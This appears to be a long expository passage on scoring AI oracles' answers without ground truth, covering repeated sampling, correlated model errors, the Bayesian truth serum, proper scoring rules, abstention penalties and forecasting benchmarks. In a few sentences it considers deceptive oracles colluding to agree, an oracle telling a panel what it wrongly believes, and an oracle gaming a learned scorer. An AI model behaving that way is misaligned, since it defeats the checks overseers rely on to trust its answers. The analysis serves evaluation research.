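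### Asking one system many times

Evaluators can also look for agreement by asking one model the same question repeatedly. Language models generate text partly at random, so their answers can vary, and developers often treat a consistent answer as a confident one.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was right about as often but repeated itself less. Across models and tests, the correlation between repetition and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so repetition was only weak evidence of truth.

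Repeated sampling identifies the answer a model gives most often, which may be wrong. If a model has a 70% chance of giving a particular wrong answer each time, the majority answer from 51 samples will be wrong more than 99% of the time. Extra samples average out random variation but don't correct a systematic error. Models newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, will answer more questions correctly, but this limitation applies to any model.

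### Comparing several oracles

One model's answers may all share the same source of error, so it can help to ask different models. Bostrom proposes building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. He means this to slightly reduce the risk that an oracle manipulates its users, but it could also catch ordinary mistakes.

Suppose three oracles each answer yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time, and both answers are equally likely at the start. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³). They therefore agree on 52% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 98.5% of the time (0.512 / 0.520). If their errors coincide fully, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so the two extra oracles add no evidence.

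In a simple model of the cases in between, the three oracles answer as a single system with probability *ρ* and independently otherwise. The correlation between any two oracles' errors is then *ρ*.

| Correlation between errors | How often all three agree | How often the agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 92.5% |
| 0.56 | 79% | 85.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

As the oracles' errors become more correlated, the oracles agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. An evaluator without ground truth sees only how often they agree, and could easily take more agreement as a sign of accuracy.

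Unanimity is also less convincing for an unlikely claim. If each yes from an independent oracle multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, three of them multiply the odds by 64. That raises a 50% chance to 98.5%, but a 1% chance only to 39%.

All of this concerns accidental errors. Deceptive oracles that share a goal may each be able to work out which lie the others will tell, and so agree without communicating.

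### How often models make the same mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes, which weakens their agreement as evidence of truth. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. People who want reliable oracles will therefore tend to choose the models whose agreement is least informative.

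More recent models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right about 92% of the time on one benchmark, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With *n* judges and an average correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is roughly

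*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

so these three were worth about 1.4. A group of ten weaker judges, with an average correlation of 0.21, was worth about 3.5.

Errors in the answer key could explain part of the correlation among accurate models. When the key is wrong and three models all give the right answer, a researcher records three matching errors. Suppose 4% of the key is wrong in a two-choice test and the models' real mistakes are independent. Models that appear 92% accurate would then show an error correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key barely changed their estimate for the ten weaker judges, but those judges were wrong so often that a few more errors made little difference. The true correlation between the strongest models may therefore be lower than 0.56.

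In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and describes the models as "a single oracle with noise". But Spiro defines a forecast's error as its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By that definition, two forecasters who both correctly give 50% for every toss of a fair coin would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that nobody could have predicted, rather than shared misconceptions.

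When models share mistakes, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. The 2026 study *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but without an answer key nobody could tell which model to follow.

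Adding models of a different kind may make errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority-vote accuracy on the first benchmark was 91.5%, below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached as a group of three. On a second benchmark, about safety, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

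Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose suitable models in advance. They measured how much a compression program could shorten two models' answers together, which depends on how many patterns the texts share. Among 38 models, the pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much correlated failure, after correction for chance, as the pairs that differed least. Differences in meaning had almost no effect by themselves. The relationship between the compression measure and correlated failure was fairly weak, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

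*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between models can identify correct answers better than a model trained to grade each step of the reasoning. It also describes a "shared-error floor", the rate at which every model gives the same wrong answer. Adding models that share the misconception doesn't lower this floor, and on open questions nobody can measure it directly.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

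Agreement is also unreliable if the systems have a reason to agree. Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules that compare a respondent's answer with other respondents' answers, never with ground truth. The simplest version pays £1 for matching another respondent chosen at random, which can reward people for hiding what they know.

Suppose respondents have to say whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and all start out thinking yes and no are equally likely. They also know that 90% of respondents would lean towards yes if Sydney were the capital, and that 60% still would if it weren't, because many people have a vague impression that it is. By Bayes' rule, a respondent who leans towards no puts the chance that Sydney is the capital at 20%, and expects 66% of the others to lean towards yes. That respondent therefore has the best chance of winning the £1 by answering yes.

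Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) corrects this by paying for answers that are more common than people predicted. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. The score is

ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + *α* Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ).

Here *k* is the respondent's answer, *x*ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer *j*, *y*ⱼ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for that share, *p*ⱼ is the respondent's own prediction, and *α* is a positive weight. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second is a proper scoring rule, which gives respondents the best expected score when they report what they really expect.

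In the Sydney example, respondents who lean towards yes put the chance that it is the capital at 60% and expect 78% of people to answer yes. If everyone is honest, the first part of the score works out as follows:

| | Answer yes | Answer no |
|---|---|---|
| Score if Sydney is the capital | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Score if Sydney is not the capital | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| Expected score for someone who leans towards yes | 0.02 | −0.33 |
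| Expected score for someone who leans towards no | −0.12 | 0.17 |

Both groups do best by answering honestly if everyone else does, so honesty is an equilibrium. This holds because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Those who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do, so they expect it to turn out more common than the average prediction. The proof assumes many respondents who start with the same beliefs and form their opinions independently, given the truth.

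But honesty is only one of several equilibria. If all respondents answer by tossing a coin and predict an even split, every answer earns ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 and nobody gains by switching. They could also all swap yes and no, in both their answers and their predictions, and earn as much as they would by being honest, so the score can't be used to tell honest oracles from ones that have all settled on the reverse.

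Prelec and colleagues later used the same idea to choose between answers, in their "surprisingly popular" method (2017). In the example, 60% of respondents wrongly answer yes (the capital is Canberra), but on average respondents predict that 73% will. "No" is therefore more common than predicted, so the method selects it even though most respondents answered yes. This depends on a minority who know the right answer and also know that most people don't. If every model shares the misconception, there is no such minority, and the truth serum rewards them all for sincerely reporting a false belief.

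*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tries a loose adaptation of Prelec's method on three language models that mark students' work. It averages the models' predicted distributions of marks and picks the mark with the most weight, whereas Prelec's method picks the answer that is more common than respondents predicted. Three models are also far from a large group of independent respondents. A payment can affect a model's honesty only if developers use it in training, and the model might then learn any of the equilibria.

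### Eliciting answers that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used consistency to obtain answers from a model rather than to score them. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives a model a large set of claims and searches for true-or-false labels that fit together.

It scores a set of labels in two ways. Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others. If the labels follow one idea that the model understands, such as whether a calculation is correct, each should be easy to infer from the rest. But labelling everything "true" would be easy to predict too, so the method also subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The total is

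*α* × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions),

where *α* sets the balance between the two. The search begins with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time and resolves any contradictions. It always keeps a change that improves the score, and early on it sometimes keeps one that doesn't, so that it doesn't get stuck with its first guesses.

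The researchers then trained models on these labels and compared them with models trained on the benchmarks' own answers:

| Task | Accuracy with the method's labels | Accuracy with the benchmark's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% |

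People guessed the blog authors' gender correctly only 60% of the time, so the method elicited an ability that its users lacked. On a fourth task, judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, its labels led to 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for human labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. A model trained by Anthropic did the scoring, so this result depends on how accurate that model is.

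Mutual predictability seems to matter more than logical consistency. An earlier method, which searched a model's internal activity for answers that satisfied simple logical constraints, reached only 63% on TruthfulQA in the researchers' comparison. Many features of a text besides truth can satisfy those constraints.

The method finds a concept that is already natural to the model, which may not be the one its users have in mind. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the method to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the Llama models in the main experiments had seen some of the benchmark answers during training, though they argue this is unlikely to explain all the results.

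A language model has probably learned the concepts "true" and "what most experts believe" well, and a set of labels based on either one would predict one another. The TruthfulQA result is some evidence that the method can avoid popular misconceptions, but experts had already corrected those misconceptions in writing. On an open question where the experts are wrong, labels that follow expert opinion could be as consistent with one another as labels that follow the truth.

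## Scoring confidence, refusals and predictions

Consistency checks compare an oracle's probabilities with one another, so they don't require known outcomes. When the outcomes are known, an evaluator can also use a rule that scores an answer such as "70%" against what happened.

### Calibration

If an oracle gives a 70% chance of rain and the day is dry, that doesn't show the forecast was bad, because a dry day should follow a 70% forecast three times in ten. An evaluator therefore has to judge many forecasts together. An oracle is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. When there are few forecasts, luck can skew the result. If a perfectly calibrated oracle gives a 70% chance of rain on 50 separate days, it could easily rain on as few as 29 of them or as many as 41.

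Calibrated answers can still be almost useless. In a town where it rains on 40 days in every 100, one forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain every day. Another says 70% on 50 of the days, 35 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which are wet. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps a farmer decide when to cut hay. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a language model could be calibrated, in a weak sense, without knowing anything about the language, by treating every possible text as equally likely. An oracle could be calibrated about birthdays in the same way, by giving every date a 1-in-365 chance.

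### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score, the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, distinguishes the two weather forecasters. A lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

An oracle gets its best expected Brier score by reporting what it believes. If it believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *q*, its expected score is

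*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The reported probability affects only the term (*q* − *p*)², which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule.

Suppose an oracle estimates that a bill has a 70% chance of passing. Its expected score, where lower is better, is 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 90% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. Exaggerating would improve its score whenever the bill passed, but over many such bills it would lose more on the failures than it gained on the successes. Some reasonable-looking scores reward exaggeration. If the evaluator used the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

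The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it is never above zero, and higher is better. The two weather forecasters compare as follows:

| | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 40% | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| Says 70% or 10% | 0.15 | −0.47 |

A calibrated forecaster's Brier score is the score from always stating the base rate (here, a score of 0.24) minus the average squared distance of the forecasts from that base rate (here, 0.3² = 0.09). So among calibrated forecasters, the one whose forecasts vary most scores best.

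The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. If a disaster happens, an oracle that gave it a 1% chance and one that gave it a 0.01% chance get nearly the same Brier scores, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. An oracle that gave it no chance gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which later successes cannot offset. The logarithmic score is the better choice when the asker needs to know whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, as long as the asker accepts that one very bad answer can dominate the result.

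Neither score is much use for comparing forecasters who answer different questions. A perfect forecaster of coin tosses gets a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who gives a 1% chance to events that happen 1% of the time gets about 0.01.

Scoring only an oracle's confidence in its answers can also reward wrong answers. An oracle that answered "Paris" to every question with 1% confidence would get an excellent Brier score, because nearly all its answers would be wrong and its low confidence would be accurate. One remedy is to give a point for each right answer and then subtract the Brier score. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the oracle reports *p* as its confidence, its expected score is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

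### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most tests mark each answer right or wrong, without requiring a probability, and give no points for "I don't know". If an oracle has no information about someone's birthday, guessing a date gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while answering "I don't know" gives it no chance. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason language models keep making things up, since developers tune and choose models by their scores on such tests.

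Their remedy is to give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with the threshold *t* stated in the question. An answer with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is above *t*.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
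|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives it as 3.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a smaller scale, with 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. On this scale the rule has a close connection with the Brier score. Suppose an oracle has confidence *q* and answers at every threshold below *q*. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

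∫₀^*q* (*c* − *t*) d*t* = ½[*c* − (*q* − *c*)²],

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is half of the score that gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. Asking an oracle for its confidence is therefore like testing it at every threshold at once, provided that it would act on the confidence it states.

### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of them mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may rate below a fair response containing invented facts. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four older benchmarks that still dominate leaderboards also give no credit for abstaining.

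Some evaluators do penalise errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests commercial systems that look up documents before they answer, subtracts four points for a wrong answer, so answering improves a system's expected score only when it is more than 80% confident. The paper doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, because the aim is to measure how they behave for ordinary customers. Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely state a confidence threshold, but they argue that a system can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been told about.

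On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of it wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. *FinCutBench* (2026) offers a more recent and more extreme case. It tests how far a model's financial knowledge extends in time, using multiple-choice questions about January to September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol got 41.7% right when it had to choose an option. When it could say "I don't know", it did so 87.4% of the time, and 75.6% of its remaining answers were right. The penalties change which behaviour looks better:

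| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score when forced to answer | Average score when allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −1.33 | about 0 |

The last figure is close to zero because about 75% of the answers Sol gave were right, which is the break-even point for a penalty of 3. Sol would have scored about the same by never answering.

### Whether models follow the stated penalty

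A penalty for wrong answers gives a system a reason to abstain when it is unsure, but doesn't help it judge how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions, with the scoring rule stated in each question. All four abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

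The same experiment tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no scoring rule stated, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but also cut its right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the models used a different version, in which they picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

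How often smaller models abstain depends mostly on the prompt's wording. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models on short factual questions. At a confidence threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the threshold slightly lowered the rate. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is estimating how likely it is to be right.

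Moon also tried deciding for the models whether they should answer. He asked each model whether its answer was right, used questions with known answers to convert its reply into a realistic probability, and released the answer only if that probability was above a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this clearly beat letting the models decide. But when he worked out the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than always abstaining. Anyone who calibrates an oracle on questions with known answers and then uses it on open ones also relies on the calibration carrying over, probably to questions that differ more than the two trivia sets did.

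### Forecasts that time will settle

Forecasting lets evaluators score probabilities on questions that were open when the oracle answered. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, keeps adding new questions and accepts forecasts only on questions that have not yet resolved. The paper that introduced it, *ForecastBench* (2024), reported that the best language models did worse than superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), that comparison used 200 questions, and each person answered 20 of them, chosen at random.

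A July 2026 analysis by the institute suggested that AI systems had since reached parity with superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, explains that parity here means "statistically indistinguishable", which is a weaker claim than equality. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, then 200 independent questions can measure the average difference only to within about 0.03, so a real advantage of 0.02 could go undetected.

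In February 2026, *Metaculus Launches FutureEval to Track AI Forecasting Accuracy* (Metaculus, 2026) announced the site's own benchmark and projected that AI systems would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants, and Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches. A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasters the best expected score, not the best chance of coming first, so an entrant who cares only about winning may do better by exaggerating their probabilities. Still, an AI system that regularly finishes near the top of a large field is very unlikely to be a poor forecaster.

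Scoring only future events protects against leaked outcomes, but it is slow. Some companies therefore also give their systems snapshots of old data and test them on past events. An outcome can still leak if the underlying language model finished training after the event, or if somebody later edited a page in the snapshot.

Luck is harder to remove. *The forecasting proficiency test*, from Telling the Future, estimates that it takes around 100 distinct questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. A benchmark can have many more questions than that and still cover few separate events. For example, a hundred questions about the effects of one war may all depend on whether it ends by June. If the average correlation between their outcomes were 0.1, they would be worth only about nine independent questions by the formula for correlated judges.

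Betting profits are weaker evidence than they look for a similar reason. Hindustan Times describes a developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it comes from the extreme end of a very large group of traders. Bettors also choose which questions to bet on.

Forecasting tests tend to use questions that resolve soon and clearly. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes ForecastBench for including questions about chess players' ratings, and Metaculus's series for AI systems for including questions about podcast rankings. Few people would consult an oracle about either. Accuracy also falls as forecasts look further ahead. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60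 days ahead. That is impressive, but it is little evidence of how accurate forecasts would be over 30 years.

It is also unclear how far success on ordinary questions carries over to conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. The experts its author spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

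### When the answer comes late or never

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. It warned that nobody might be able to measure the fall, because the country doesn't routinely count colds. Even if somebody does measure it, the result will come too late to improve the forecaster. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) lists this lack of fast feedback among the main obstacles to long-term forecasting.

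One substitute is to ask the oracle what a panel of experts will conclude after studying the question, perhaps several years later, and to use the panel's verdict as the outcome. To keep costs down, an organiser with 1,000 questions can convene panels on a random 50. The oracle's best report on each question stays the same as long as it can't tell which questions will be chosen.

However, the proof for the Brier score now applies to the panel's verdict rather than the truth. Suppose a panel reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. An oracle that gives a claim a probability *p* of being true expects the panel to accept it with probability 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), so if it is 95% sure of the claim, it should report 77%. An organiser who knew how often panels err could convert this back to 95%. But if the oracle is sure that the claim is true and also sure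 that the panel shares a popular misconception about it, it can expect the best score by reporting a probability close to zero. It then has an incentive to act like the human simulator in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The panel also shouldn't see the oracle's answer before reaching its verdict, since a persuasive answer could change that verdict.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) replaces the panel with other forecasters. It divides people with strong track records into two independent groups and scores each person by how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The scores are available immediately, even for questions that never resolve, such as how many people a mask mandate would save. A conditional forecast doesn't answer that question well, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so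 deaths may be higher where mandates are in place, even if they work.

The method relies on forecasters expecting each other to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the careful work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

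In their first study, forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with neither incentive. This is the best experimental evidence for any of these substitutes, but the study had to use questions whose outcomes became known, and it tested people rather than AI systems. In the second study, superforecasters estimated the effects of 13 American policies on COVID-19 deaths. The researchers say the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight, though nobody can observe what would have happened without each policy.

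Private information is a weakness of this method, because a forecaster who finds something the other group will miss scores better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues respond that large groups miss little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5% (0.9^50). Fifty copies of one AI model don't provide this protection, because they tend to overlook the same things, and they could all score very well while making the same mistake.

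### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast stands in for the truth, on the reasoning that the last forecaster has seen the most information.

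Each forecaster's payment depends on how much they improved on the forecast before theirs. If the previous forecast was *a*, theirs is *q* and the final one is *r*, they receive

*r* ln(*q*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *a*)).

Suppose the forecast stands at 50% and Anna moves it to 70%. If the final forecast is 80%, she gains 0.17. If it is 40%, she loses 0.17. Someone who merely repeats the previous forecast gains nothing, even if everyone else does the same. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because too little new information would arrive after their forecasts for the final one to be a fair test of them.

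Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough forecasters take part and all of them are rational, start from the same beliefs and have private information that is independent given the truth. AI models often share mistakes, so they fail the independence requirement. Anyone who corrected a shared misconception would lose money when the final forecast repeated it.

Experimental support for self-resolving markets is thin. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The result is no evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had believed that real results would settle their bets. The review also warns that if traders in an ordinary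 market knew in advance that it would settle on its own price, the market would be a bubble, because nothing outside it would anchor the price.

### Leaving the question to future AI

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting methods, has proposed letting future, more capable AI systems settle questions that people can't settle now. A forecaster today would state a probability, and a later system would study the question and decide the answer. It could read far more than a human panel and might work out policy effects that today's economists still argue about.

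This would help most where the evidence already exists but is too difficult or laborious to interpret, and much less where nobody recorded it. If no one counted colds in 2026, a later system can at best estimate how many there were.

The proposal doesn't remove the problem of scoring open questions, because the later system is also an oracle and people would have to decide whether to trust its verdicts, though they may have better tools by then. If the later system learned from today's models or their writings, it might repeat their mistakes and score those wrong answers highly. People could test a small version of the idea now by having current systems settle old disputes from the evidence available at the time, then comparing the verdicts with what researchers have since established. They would have to keep the later findings out of the systems' training data, which would be difficult.

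Developers also can't train an oracle today on a verdict that is years away. A person may work harder now for a prize in 2040, but developers who train an oracle with rewards need the scores during training. They could train a second model to predict the verdicts and use its predictions as scores, but the oracle would then learn to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Finally, some outcomes would prevent a prediction from being scored. Suppose people ask an oracle for the chance of a war before 2060 that would leave no AI system to settle the question. The oracle is scored only if the war doesn't happen, so answering 0% earns the best score whatever the oracle believes.

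## Informative answers and useful answers

An oracle can get an excellent logarithmic score on questions whose answers nobody needs. It can also give only true answers and still leave the asker with a false belief. To judge whether its answers are useful, an evaluator must look at what the asker does with them and how the asker fares afterwards.

### True answers that mislead

*The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2* (Potts, 2007) gives the example of someone who has lost a wallet and asks a companion where it is. The companion replies, "I saw it on the kitchen table earlier." This may well be true, but the wallet is now in the companion's pocket. A fact-checker with a photograph of the wallet on the table would mark the reply as correct, even though it would lead the asker to search the wrong place.

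*True understanding comes from passing exams*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes how an oracle could do the same on a larger scale. The oracle might correctly report that a strategy will reduce the incidence of cancer but leave out that this is because everyone will be dead.

### How much an answer narrows the possibilities

One way to rank true answers is by how much uncertainty they remove. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for possibilities with probabilities *p* is

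Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*).

Entropy is roughly the number of yes/no questions someone would need, on average, to find the answer. If a leak is equally likely to be in any of eight flats, the entropy is 3 bits, because each question can halve the list and three questions will find the leak. The answer "Water is escaping somewhere" removes no bits, an answer that narrows the list to four flats removes one, and the number of the right flat removes all three.

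In *Utility, informativity and protocols*, van Rooy defines an answer's informativeness as the entropy before the answer minus the entropy after it, and points out that this can be negative. Suppose the owner of a building is 90% sure that a leak is in the cellar and otherwise suspects the third floor. She then learns that a plumber replaced the cellar valve last week, which leaves her at 50% for each. Her uncertainty has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the answer scores −0.53, although it has corrected her overconfidence. The average over all possible answers to a question is never negative, but an evaluator who scored answers one at a time would penalise an oracle for making overconfident people less certain.

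A related measure, relative entropy, avoids this by asking how far the answer moves the asker's probabilities:

Σ *p*(after) log₂(*p*(after) / *p*(before)).

By this measure, the news about the valve is worth 0.74 bits. But neither measure depends on what is at stake. The winning numbers in a lottery that draws six balls from 59 carry about 25 bits, because there are about 45 million combinations, yet they are useless to someone who didn't buy a ticket. Knowing whether the gas is on may save a life, though the answer carries at most one bit.

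### What an answer is worth to someone with a decision to make

Decision theorists value an answer by how much it improves the asker's choice. Suppose a farmer can plant a crop that earns £100,000 in a wet summer and loses £50,000 in a dry one. The chance of a wet summer is 40%, and leaving the field empty earns nothing. Planting has an expected gain of £10,000 (0.4 × £100,000 − 0.6 × £50,000), so without further information the farmer should plant.

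If an oracle could tell the farmer for certain which kind of summer was coming, the farmer would plant only in wet summers. The expected gain would be 0.4 × 100 = 40, so a perfect answer would be worth 30.

Now suppose the oracle is right 80% of the time, in wet and dry summers alike. In 100 summers, it would answer "wet" in 32 of the 40 wet ones and in 12 of the 60 dry ones. A farmer who planted only when the answer was "wet" would gain (32 × 100 − 12 × 50) / 100 = 26 on average, so the answer is worth 16.

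With an accuracy of 55%, the oracle would answer "dry" in 18 wet summers and 33 dry ones. Planting in those 51 summers would still produce a net gain (18 × 100 − 33 × 50 = 150). The farmer should therefore plant regardless of the oracle's answer, so the answer is worth nothing.

| Accuracy of the answer | Average information (bits) | Value to the farmer (£ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.97 | 30 |
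| 80% | 0.27 | 16 |
| 55% | 0.01 | 0 |

The 80% accurate answer carries just over a quarter of the information in a perfect answer but has more than half of its value. If the crop made a small profit even in dry summers, a perfect forecast would still carry 0.97 bits but would be worth nothing, because the farmer would plant whatever it predicted.

If the oracle's accuracy *r* is at least 4/7, or about 57%, the value of its answer is 70*r* − 40. Just below that, the value is zero only if the farmer knows how unreliable the oracle is. A farmer who left the field empty whenever an oracle with 55% accuracy answered "dry" would be worse off by 1.5 on average than one who never asked. Evaluators often can't say how accurate an oracle is on open questions. If the accuracy could be anywhere from 55% to 80%, the answer could be worth anything from −1.5 to 16 to a farmer who follows it.

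### Good news and bad news

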